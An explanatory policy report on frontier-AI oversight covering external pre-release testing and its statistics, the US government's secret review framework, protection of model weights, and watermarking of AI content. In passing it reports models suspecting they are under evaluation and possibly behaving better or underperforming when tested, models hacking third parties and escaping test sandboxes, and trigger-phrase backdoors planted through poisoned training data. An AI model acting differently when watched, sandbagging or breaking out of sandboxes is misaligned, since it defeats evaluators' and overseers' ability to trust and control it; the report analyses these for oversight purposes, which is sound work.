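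If a company records an evaluator's test questions, it can train the model to pass, and later results will mean little. The Code therefore forbids companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluator's express permission.

### What companies have disclosed

The Future of Life Institute checked eight companies against the Code's rules on outside testing, using the companies' documents and survey answers. The table shows its findings. The models date from 2025, and most of the leading companies have since replaced theirs. The time given for Anthropic comes from Charnock and colleagues.

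| Company and model | Named evaluators | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Early version of the model, through an interface | Less than a week |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including the UK and US government bodies | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None named | Black-box, safety filters off | Three to five weeks |
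| xAI, Grok 4 | None named | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not stated |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No outside testing mentioned | — | — |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No outside testing mentioned | — | — |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No outside testing mentioned | — | — |

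Five of the eight companies reported outside tests, and three of those named their testers. None of the entries mentions an evaluator who could see activations or gradients, so these tests appear to have given AL1 access to the model itself. Only xAI's longest test clearly exceeded the Code's 20 business days (four weeks), though Google DeepMind's may have too. But xAI named no evaluator, so nobody outside the company can ask one how it used the time. A company could meet an indicator such as "gave an external evaluator at least 20 days" without telling the public much about the quality of the test.

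Companies also differed in which version they had tested. OpenAI gave evaluators early versions and final launch candidates. xAI reported that it released the same version that had gone through the final round of tests. Anthropic's evaluators tested pre-release snapshots, and Anthropic then tried to reproduce their initial findings on both the snapshots and the final version. Any of these approaches can work, but if a developer keeps training a model after the evaluator has finished, someone has to repeat at least the most important tests.

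"Before release" can mean before wide internal use or only before public release. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished after it had deployed the model widely to its own staff, whereas xAI and Z.ai reported finishing theirs before broad internal use. A model that can write code and use a network can cause damage from inside the company. A duty could therefore require a short test for cyber abilities and unauthorised actions before wide internal use, and the full set of tests before public release.

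### Running the tests

A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the evaluator used it badly. The Code requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities with at least as much skill as the attackers in the scenario would, and to give the model the tools it will have in use. Someone also has to read the transcripts, because a model could fail 40 hacking tasks due to a broken login script rather than a lack of ability.

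Testing can itself cause harm. Taylor (2026) recalls in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked third parties during testing, according to a series of disclosures in the summer of 2026. Taylor, who founded the US testing centre and now runs an AI company, concludes that powerful systems need consistent checks against public benchmarks. A more immediate lesson is that the testing agreement should specify who isolates the test environment from the internet, who watches the run and who can stop it. Otherwise the company and the evaluator may each assume that the other is responsible for these tasks.

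**What a clean result supports.** Suppose an evaluator makes *n* attempts to get a model to do something forbidden, and it never does. If the true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. A report that a model "passed all 50 tests" therefore supports only a claim of "under 6%". A claim of "under 1%" requires 300 clean trials, and "under 1 in 10,000" requires 30,000.

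If an evaluator sees one failure in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the evaluator needs around 475 trials instead of 300 to support "under 1%".

Even a low failure rate can mean many failures. If people make ten million relevant requests a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 produces a thousand failures daily. Attackers can also keep trying. At a failure rate of 1% per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The acceptable rate depends on the harm. A limit of 1% may be fine for rude answers but is far too high for help with a biological weapon.

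The calculation also assumes that trials are independent. If an evaluator writes 30 versions of each of ten requests, it has 300 trials, but the model may respond to all 30 versions of a request in much the same way. The effective number of trials could then be closer to ten, for which the bound is about 26% (3/*n* is too rough for so small a number). A test report should therefore give the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of trials.

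The most demanding assumption is that the tests resemble real use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, clean trials mostly show how it behaves when it is suspicious. In the worst case, only the other 4% of trials show how it behaves when it isn't. That would leave 12 trials out of 300, raising the upper bound from 1% to about 22%. With 30,000 trials, it would leave 1,200, raising the upper bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400.

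This worst case may not hold. A model can suspect that it is being tested and act no differently, and it may have the same suspicion in ordinary use, in which case the tests resemble use better than the 96% suggests. More trials of the same sort will not show whether suspicion changes behaviour. The evaluator can build tests from real tasks, so that the model has less to notice. With access to the model's internals, it can also try to reduce the suspicion directly. Tlaie and Farrell describe steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's activations that shift its behaviour in a predictable direction. An evaluator could look for one that makes the model less suspicious and rerun the same tests. If failures go up, the original clean result was misleading. If they don't, that is some reassurance, though the vector may not have worked.

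Suspicion can also lead a model to underperform on capability tests, and the Code requires companies to use techniques that minimise this risk.

### Reporting and deciding on release

The evaluator should report which version of the model it tested, what access and how much time it had, how many trials it ran and how many failed. The regulator needs the full report, and the contract should specify who may publish the findings.

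Under the Code, the company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, starting with identifying the risks. The appendix on outside testing gives the evaluator no veto. This is defensible, since an evaluator who has tested one risk for three weeks can't weigh everything that matters to a release. But a company that has already announced a launch date will find reasons to call a result acceptable. It is much better for the company to write down before testing which results would delay the release.

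Repeated testing creates another problem. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials cleanly. If the developer makes changes that don't help and tests again, up to ten times in all, the chance of at least one clean round is about 40%. Someone who sees only that clean round will think that the developer fixed the model. A duty could deal with both problems in a few lines:

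> Before testing starts, the developer must record which results would delay release and send this record to the regulator. If a test produces such a result, the developer must not release the model until it has corrected the cause and an external evaluator has tested the corrected version on tasks the developer has not seen. The developer must report every round of testing, including those the model failed.

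The second sentence binds the developer to its own criteria, which could be lax. The regulator would still need the power to reject them.

### The US government's review under Executive Order 14409

The review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 covers only models that do well enough on the classified cyber benchmark. The order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, to consult other officials before deciding when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

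Under the voluntary framework the order calls for, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. The developer can work with the government to choose those partners. The order requires the framework to protect confidentiality and intellectual property, but it sets no minimum length for the review and does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or discrimination.

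Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Just Security reports that an earlier draft, which President Trump withdrew hours before its planned signing in May, had a 90-day review window. The final order cut the window to 30 days and added the clause against a mandate, though review was not mandatory in the earlier draft either.

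The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the framework itself is unclassified but still not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release the framework, and that the text disclaims any restriction on open models after their release.

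The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then a coalition from the left and right was calling for its publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it unclear even which models it covered. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published around the start of November.

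Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company has kept to the framework. They don't even have a list of participants. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The benchmark tasks are kept secret for good reasons, since publishing them could help attackers and let companies train for the test, but those reasons don't apply to the procedure, the deadlines or the names of participants.

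It is also debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. In June the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a step the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI initially limited access to its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

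Reporting from December supports that view. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the agency's private dealings with the labs to a secret regulatory regime. The forum user interstice (2026), who reposted the article, highlighted its report that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. The administration also asked labs to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption, but it is unclear whether they all did.

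None of this necessarily contradicts section 3(c), which only bars reading a licensing power into that section. Section 5 doesn't change the agencies' existing legal authority. A company that declines the review breaks no rule in the order, but the order doesn't protect it from the government's other powers.

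## Guarding model weights against insiders and intruders

Tests before release assess a model as its developer will run it, with filters, monitoring and the power to cut off a user. Someone who steals the weights avoids all these safeguards and can fine-tune the copy until it stops refusing requests. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, compares GPT-4's reported training cost of $78 million with the cost of running a finished model, which was less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

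The developer can't recall a stolen copy because it is an ordinary file, though a very large one. The thief can duplicate it exactly, keep it offline and pass it on, and the developer can't tell when someone runs it. Takedown requests help only a little. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says their effect depends partly on a model's size, because large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A court can reach a data centre more easily than a stranger's hard drive, but shutting down one copy leaves the others. RAND cited leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, and considered at least one of them an irreversible leak of a leading model.

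The 2023 commitment protects only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so it doesn't cover open-weight releases. This exclusion makes sense for security, since guarding copies is pointless once anyone can download the model, but it also lets the developer decide when the duty ends. Publishing a model breaks no promise about security, even though it may endanger the public as much as a leak by an engineer, which would be a security failure. The decision to publish therefore has to rest on the tests and release criteria. Developers of open models still need to protect the weights until publication day, because a leak could pre-empt a decision to hold the model back.

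### Deciding whom to defend against

A company must decide who might try to steal its weights before it can judge whether they are secure. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways attackers could gain access to weights, and defined five security levels (SLs) by the kind of attacker a system should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
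|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside reviews, a funded incident response |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An insider threat programme, approval by several people, tests by an elite outside team |
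| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on data leaving the system, integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The definition of SL5, the highest level, is more tentative than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but not on the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top state operation.

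RAND's security levels don't cover insider threats until SL3, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. So a company that signed the 2023 commitments but has reached only SL2 has probably not kept its promise on insider threats.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI labs, wants to make the level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on measures that a company must start years in advance, such as special buildings and chips with better security features. The outside attacker in the EU Code has a hundredth of the people and about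 a thousandth of the money, and seems closest to SL3.

Researchers have also extended RAND's scheme beyond stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, set out five parallel levels for protecting the techniques that improve models. These techniques are harder to protect than weights because a few lines of code or a brief conversation can reveal one. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes applying SL4 and SL5 to tampering, in which an attacker tries to change the model rather than copy it.

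The EU Code requires each signatory to write its own "Security Goal" specifying which attackers its measures should stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any others it expects. The signatory must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities. A company could still set a modest goal that is easy to meet, so if the goal leaves out hostile states, a regulator should probably start by asking why.

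The Code also lets companies add protection in stages as a model becomes more capable. This works for software settings but works badly for a secure building, which a company has to start constructing long before it knows whether the model will need one.

### Controlling copies and access

**Listing the copies.** To protect its weights, a developer has to know where every copy is. The Code's default is a secure internal register of every device and location that stores them. The register should include backups, half-trained versions, copies at cloud providers and copies sent out for testing. According to Fortune (2026), relying partly on Axios, the US government's review framework provides for high-security environments for submitted models, with detailed access logs and limits on employees' access. The framework is unpublished, so a developer that hasn't seen it would have to ask about these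 terms before submitting anything.

Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key, so the register needs to cover the keys too. Under the Code, a company should decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't retain them. Where appropriate, it should also use confidential computing, in which the hardware hides the weights even from someone who controls the rest of the machine. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though in 2024 it wasn't ready for production use. Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps in commercial AI chips, whose makers don't plan for physical attacks.

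The 2023 commitment limits access to people "whose job function requires it", which a company can read broadly. Most people who work with a model need to send it inputs or adjust it, and very few need to copy the file. RAND therefore recommends narrow software interfaces that let staff use the weights without being able to copy them. The Code requires companies to limit how many people can access the weights without such an interface.

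Experts disagree about how few people should have access to the weights. Some of those RAND interviewed insisted on the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With *N* people, the chance of at least one thief is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is about 2% for 20 people and 39% for 500.

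Joint approval means nobody can copy the weights alone, so a theft takes two dishonest people. If each person again has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dishonest in a given year, the chance of having at least two dishonest people falls to about 0.02% in the group of 20, but only to 9% in the group of 500. Joint approval therefore works much better once a company has cut the number of people with access. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and the true benefit is smaller because real thieves recruit each other. A company can recover some of the lost benefit by not letting people choose their own approver.

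RAND's SL3 includes approval by several people, and Thiergart and colleagues require it for critical operations. The Code's default security measures don't mention it, which is a surprising gap.

Model weights are large, so limiting how fast data can leave a system makes them slower to steal. If the only link out carries 100 megabytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model takes under six hours. At one megabyte a second, it takes 23 days. A server that sends text to a thousand people at once needs only about a fifth of a megabyte a second, so a tight limit needn't interfere with an ordinary chatbot.

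Protecting model weights may interfere with research. Under the SL5 draft, staff would have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues concede could make training across several sites infeasible. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

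### Screening, detection and response

The Code has four default measures against insiders:

- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access;
- training for staff on how to recognise and report insider threats;
- sandboxes (isolated environments) around models, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out;
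- checks of training data for signs of tampering.

A background check can find a criminal record or a false CV, but not a debt that an employee will run up next year or a threat that a foreign government will later make against a relative. The SL5 draft goes further, with five tiers of vetting and closer monitoring at each tier, but it expresses doubt about whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a top intelligence service. It lists government involvement as an open question.

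Sandboxes have a mixed record, as the hacking incidents during safety tests showed. Anthropic alone reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These cases involved access to other systems, not stolen weights, but if a model can reach the internet from a sandbox, there is one less obstacle to copying the weights out.

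The check for tampered data guards against sabotage. An insider who adds a few examples to the training data might train the model to behave badly whenever its input contains a particular phrase. Alerts about copying won't catch this, because the insider doesn't need to copy the weights.

The Code's default detection measures are alerts when anyone copies weights to an unmanaged device, intrusion-detection tools on all networks and devices, and a security team to act on the alerts. An insider with enough privileges may be able to delete the logs, so RAND's SL4 protects the logs in hardware.

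The team may have only hours to respond to an alert, so it needs to know in advance who can cut a network link or disable an account at any hour, even if that stops a training run worth millions. A rehearsal should also cover the case where a copy of the weights has already been stolen. The company can't retrieve it, but it can tell the government what the model can do, replace any exposed keys and check whether the thief left a way back in. Industry leaders, officials and other experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked response plans third among the most cost-effective improvements in AI security.

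Outsiders should then try to defeat these protections. At SL3, RAND calls for testing by an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, and the tests must include insider threats. The Code is less strict, calling for regular independent reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company that considers its own security team adequate can argue that it doesn't need them. The Code also calls for frequent red-teaming and periodic integrity tests of staff, but doesn't require outsiders to run them.

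### What is known about current protection

A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, said that labs' current security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights. A laptop copy would fail even SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers. The SL5 draft, whose contributors include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, treats SL5 as something labs should prepare for, which suggests that they have not yet reached it.

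In October 2026 the US government charged an insider at OpenAI. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes an engineer, employed since July 2025, who allegedly hid a recording device in an executive conference room. Staff found it on about 30 September, roughly two days after it was installed. Executives often discussed confidential research and strategy in the room, and the engineer had no authority to attend meetings there. These are allegations, and they concern conversations rather than model weights.

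Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) said the case shows the need for tighter controls on what employees can access. The case also fits the warning from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that cyber controls alone won't protect ideas. Sweeping offices for unauthorised devices might have caught a microphone, which a register of copies and a limit on outgoing data would not have done. RAND requires routine sweeps at SL3 for the premises that hold weights.

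The day before the reported discovery, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. According to Mascellino, it calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee. His account lists hacking, biological and chemical risks, but not the theft of weights. Adding it would be easy, since the same auditor could report on it to the same committee.

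### Measuring the protection

The number of people with access to the weights is easy to collect and easy to understate. A company can leave out contractors, AI agents, and administrators who have no access but could quickly grant it to themselves. Staff who share an account also count as one person. It is better to publish separate figures for those who can copy the weights, those who can change permissions, and those who can only use a restricted interface. An increase in the last group may be harmless, or even an improvement if people have moved there from the first.

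The number of copies of the weights not covered by joint approval is more informative than the percentage covered, and the right target is zero. If a company covers 95% of its 20 copies, a thief will target the one left uncovered. A count of zero may only mean that the register is incomplete, so an outside reviewer should search for unlisted copies. Joint approval can also become a habit of clicking "yes", which a company can test for by slipping in requests that the second person ought to refuse.

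**Detection in planted tests.** A planted test is a staged attempt to copy a decoy. Detecting every attempt sounds conclusive, but the number of tests limits what it can prove. The reasoning is the same as for clean safety tests. If a team catches all *n* independent attempts, the lowest detection rate *d* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

*d* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

With two tests a year, as in the draft duty on insiders above, a perfect score supports only the claim that the company detects at least 22% of attempts. Ten detections out of ten raise that figure to 74%, and reaching 95% takes 59 in a row. Running more tests is feasible, since RAND already lists automated theft attempts among the SL4 measures. But 59 runs of the same script provide an amount of evidence closer to that from one test than from 59 different ones, and the security team will soon recognise the script. A few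 inventive attempts by outsiders may reveal more, even though they support a weaker statistical claim.

Detection time matters only relative to how long a theft takes. The draft duty allows 24 hours for detection. At 100 megabytes a second, the thief in the earlier example would have finished 18 hours before that deadline, while at one megabyte a second the theft would need more than three weeks beyond it. An average can also hide slow detections. If a team catches nine attempts in ten minutes each and the tenth after a month, the median is ten minutes. A company should report its slowest detection and any attempt it missed.

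The number of problems found by an outside security review means little without the review's scope, its length and the access the reviewer had. A report with no serious findings can come from a secure company or from a reviewer who had three days and saw one office, and a long list may reflect a thorough reviewer. How quickly the company fixes serious findings is a better indicator, as long as the reviewer, not the company, decides which findings are serious and when they have been fixed. The same weakness appearing two years in a row is a bad sign whatever the total.

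A report of no detected incidents is the statistic a company will most want to publish, but it is close to worthless on its own. If thieves make three attempts in a year and the company has a 20% chance of detecting each, it will detect none of them about half the time (0.8³ is 51%). A company with a 90% chance of detecting each would miss all three only once in a thousand such years. Companies with better detection will usually have more incidents to report, so a rule that rewards low counts also rewards poor detection.

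The most capable attackers are the hardest to detect. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions last for years before discovery, and that many national security experts said the public never hears about the vast majority of top state operations. Planted tests have a known number of attempts, unlike real thefts.

### Secrecy and public proof

Companies have a good reason to keep some details of their weight security secret. A thief could use a list of who can copy the weights to find people to bribe, and a description of the alarms to avoid them. But secrecy can also hide a company's carelessness. It probably also contributed to the low scores that Wang and colleagues gave the signatories of the 2023 commitments for weight security, since the researchers could give credit only for what companies disclosed.

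A confidential audit is one way to check a company's security without publishing the details. The auditor sees everything, the regulator gets the full report, and the public learns who did the audit and what they concluded. The Code already provides part of this. Companies must describe their Security Goal and measures to the EU's AI Office, explain how the measures meet the goal, and include any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. But the public sees little of this information, and a company that has skipped independent review has no report to include.

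Auditors also need an agreed way of working. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier security red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the co-authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such services to AI labs. They disclose this conflict, and the paper was independently reviewed with it in mind. The recommendation still seems right, but the few people able to audit a frontier lab often have labs as customers.

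Certification would go further, because it lets outsiders compare companies, but it requires a standard that auditors can pass or fail a company against. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and the SL5 document is only version 0.1. *AI Integrity* recommends that NIST write voluntary standards for frontier developers. Until such standards exist, companies could get certified against existing government standards for sensitive data, some of which RAND builds into SL3 and SL4. These weren't written for model weights, and a certificate for the office network might not cover the training cluster, so readers should check which systems a certificate covers.

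The cheapest course is to publish the level without the methods. "We aim for SL3" reveals almost nothing useful to a thief, since it describes the attacker and not the defences. One objection is that a company admitting to SL2 would be advertising its weakness. That is a real cost, but serious attackers will probe the defences anyway, and the embarrassment may be what gets the budget approved. The larger problem is that anyone can claim a level. The claim needs an auditor behind it, and a few numbers that are safe to release:

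> An independent reviewer assessed every system that stores or runs our unreleased weights and found that they met SL3. The 30-day review included 12 unannounced attempts to copy decoy files, using methods the reviewer chose. We detected 11 of them, taking up to nine hours, and have since fixed the weakness that let the twelfth go undetected. The regulator has the full report.

The company should release such a statement only after fixing the problem, as it would with any security flaw. A score of eleven out of twelve also looks worse than another company's perfect score on two easy tests, so a regulator that wants honest reporting will have to set the minimum number and difficulty of the tests itself.

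## Marking AI-generated images, audio and text

Marking is one of the easier 2023 duties to check, because anyone with an account can ask a model for a picture and see whether the file carries a mark. Testing how a company guards its model weights, by contrast, requires the company's permission. The EU, California and China now all require some form of marking by law. It is harder to establish what a mark proves once other people have copied, cropped and reposted the picture.

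### The 2023 duty

The White House commitment on marking covers audio and visual content from companies' publicly available systems, but not text. The watermark or metadata should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Companies also agreed to develop a tool, or an interface for other software, that determines whether their system created a particular file.

The wording has some large gaps. The watermarking duty applies only to systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", so a company that never finishes its watermark never has to use it. Companies also promise to develop a detection tool but don't specify who may use it, so a company could keep its tool in-house without breaking the promise. The exemptions seem reasonable. They cover content that people can readily tell from reality, and voices designed to be recognisable as a company's AI, such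 as an assistant's default voice.

Wang and colleagues split the commitment into four yes-or-no indicators: a mark for audio, a mark for visual content, a detection tool, and work with the industry on a common technical framework. The indicators are a poor fit for a signatory that makes no audio or images, and none includes an error rate.

### Signed provenance metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as the date of a photograph. Anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata. C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, makes changes detectable by adding a digital signature. Software shows the result to users as "Content Credentials". It works like this:

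1. The generator writes a record of which tool made the file, when, and whether AI was involved.
2. It computes a hash of the content and adds it to the record. A hash is a short string that comes out completely different if the content changes even slightly.
3. It signs the record with a private key that only the company holds. A certificate ties that key to the company's name.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, then checks the signature and the certificate. If someone has altered the picture or the record, the check fails.
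5. If a person edits the file in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed record that refers to the old one, so the file carries its own history.

A valid credential is strong evidence that the named company's key signed this exact file, but it doesn't show that the picture is accurate or honestly captioned. It also doesn't mean that the picture came from an AI. Camera makers and photo editors use the same standard, so the viewer has to read the record to see whether it lists AI use.

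The main weakness is that the record is stored alongside the content and is easily lost. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ordinary ways this happens.

### Watermarks in images and sound

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it stays with the content wherever it is shared. To mark an image, a program makes tiny changes across the pixels that together encode a string of bits. A matching detector reads the bits back and compares them with the company's string. Audio watermarks work the same way, using changes too faint to hear. Ordinary editing damages some of the bits, so the detector has to accept imperfect matches, and someone has to decide how close a match must be.

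Suppose the string has 48 bits and the detector declares a watermark when at least 40 match. In an unmarked image each bit matches by luck half the time. With C(48, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 48, the chance of a false match is:

[C(48, 40) + C(48, 41) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁶

At that rate, about 1.7 in a million, a service that checks a billion unmarked images would wrongly identify roughly 1,650 of them as AI-made.

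A stricter threshold reduces the false matches but misses more damaged watermarks. The table shows the trade-off, assuming that editing corrupts each bit independently.

| Bits that must match | False matches per billion unmarked images | Watermarks found if editing corrupts 10% of bits | Watermarks found if editing corrupts 20% of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 of 48 | About 1 | 47% | 2% |
| 40 of 48 | About 1,650 | 95% | 36% |
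| 36 of 48 | About 359,000 | 99.9% | 85% |

A company can therefore advertise excellent survival or an excellent false-match rate just by moving the threshold. Either number means little unless the company reports both, measured at the same threshold.

The false-match figures are also calculated as if the bits read from an unmarked image were as random as coin flips. A real detector may produce certain bits more often on images such as blank walls or line drawings, so the company needs to test it on real unmarked images. By the same 3/*n* rule used for clean safety tests, supporting a claim of "under one in a million" requires about three million unmarked images with no false matches.

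### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is hidden in the model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several candidates would do equally well ("overcast" or "grey"). Normally a random number settles the choice. With the watermark, that number is calculated from a secret key and the few words before. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words match it more closely than chance would explain.

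The reliability of detection depends on how many free choices the model had. In a simplified case, each choice is between two equally good words, and the key picks one. Text from any other source will agree with the key about half the time. Twenty agreements out of twenty would happen by chance about once in a million (2⁻²⁰), so twenty free choices are enough for reliable detection if nobody edits the text.

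Now suppose that editing has reduced the agreement to 75%. With *n* choices, unmarked text agrees on *n*/2 of them on average, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. A one-in-a-million result lies about 4.75 standard deviations above the average, so we need:

0.75*n* = 0.5*n* + 4.75 × √*n*/2

This gives √*n* = 9.5, or about 90 choices. A page of prose has plenty, but a list of dates may not, because the model can't vary a correct date. Computer code also has few free choices outside its comments, for the same reason.

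The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires a watermark in text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. This code, called "the marking code" below, is separate from the safety code discussed so far. The threshold came out of discussions with major providers, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Critics had argued that watermarking must make a model's writing worse because it steers word choices. Bontcheva replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and some evidence supports her. Google DeepMind watermarked a portion of Gemini's answers and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings.

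A more practical worry is that human work will be marked as AI-generated. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to clean up or translate a press release could add an AI watermark to it. This is true of translation, where Claude chooses every word, but less likely for light proofreading, where only the few corrections can carry the watermark. Anthropic acknowledges that the detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A teacher or employer who treats a positive result as proof of authorship will sometimes accuse the wrong person.

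### Why the EU asks for both

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Bontcheva and colleagues found that in most cases no single technique meets all four requirements. Any compatible software can check signed metadata and get a precise result, but the metadata is easily lost. A watermark is much more likely to survive, but detecting it gives only a probability, and usually only the company's own detector can read it. The marking code therefore requires both for images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark.

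The marking code requires signed, time-stamped and tamper-evident metadata. It doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, interprets the requirement as one that only C2PA meets at present.

Companies may add two methods. One is to keep a fingerprint or log of everything the system produces and check suspicious files against it. This finds content that has lost its marks, but the company has to store a record of its users' output, so the marking code limits what it may keep and for how long. The other is forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI generation in unmarked content. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider this mature enough to satisfy the law.

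A company can also apply to use only one technique if it proves to regulators that one works as well as two. This may become relevant to Anthropic, whose two documents describe Content Credentials for the image files that Claude produces but don't mention a watermark in the picture itself, which the two-layer rule seems to require.

### What a detector's answer is worth

Most people who use a detector want to know how likely a flagged picture is to have come from an AI. That depends on the detector and on how common AI pictures are among those checked.

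The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how many of the images it checks are AI-made. For example, a detector might catch 90% of AI images and wrongly flag 1% of the others. If 5% of 100,000 images are AI-made, it correctly flags 4,500 of the 5,000 AI images and wrongly flags 950 of the other 95,000, so 83% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are AI-made, it correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 990, so 48% of its flags are correct. A newsroom that checks mostly genuine photographs from its own staff will therefore see a higher share of false alarms than a fact-checker who uses the same detector only on suspicious images.

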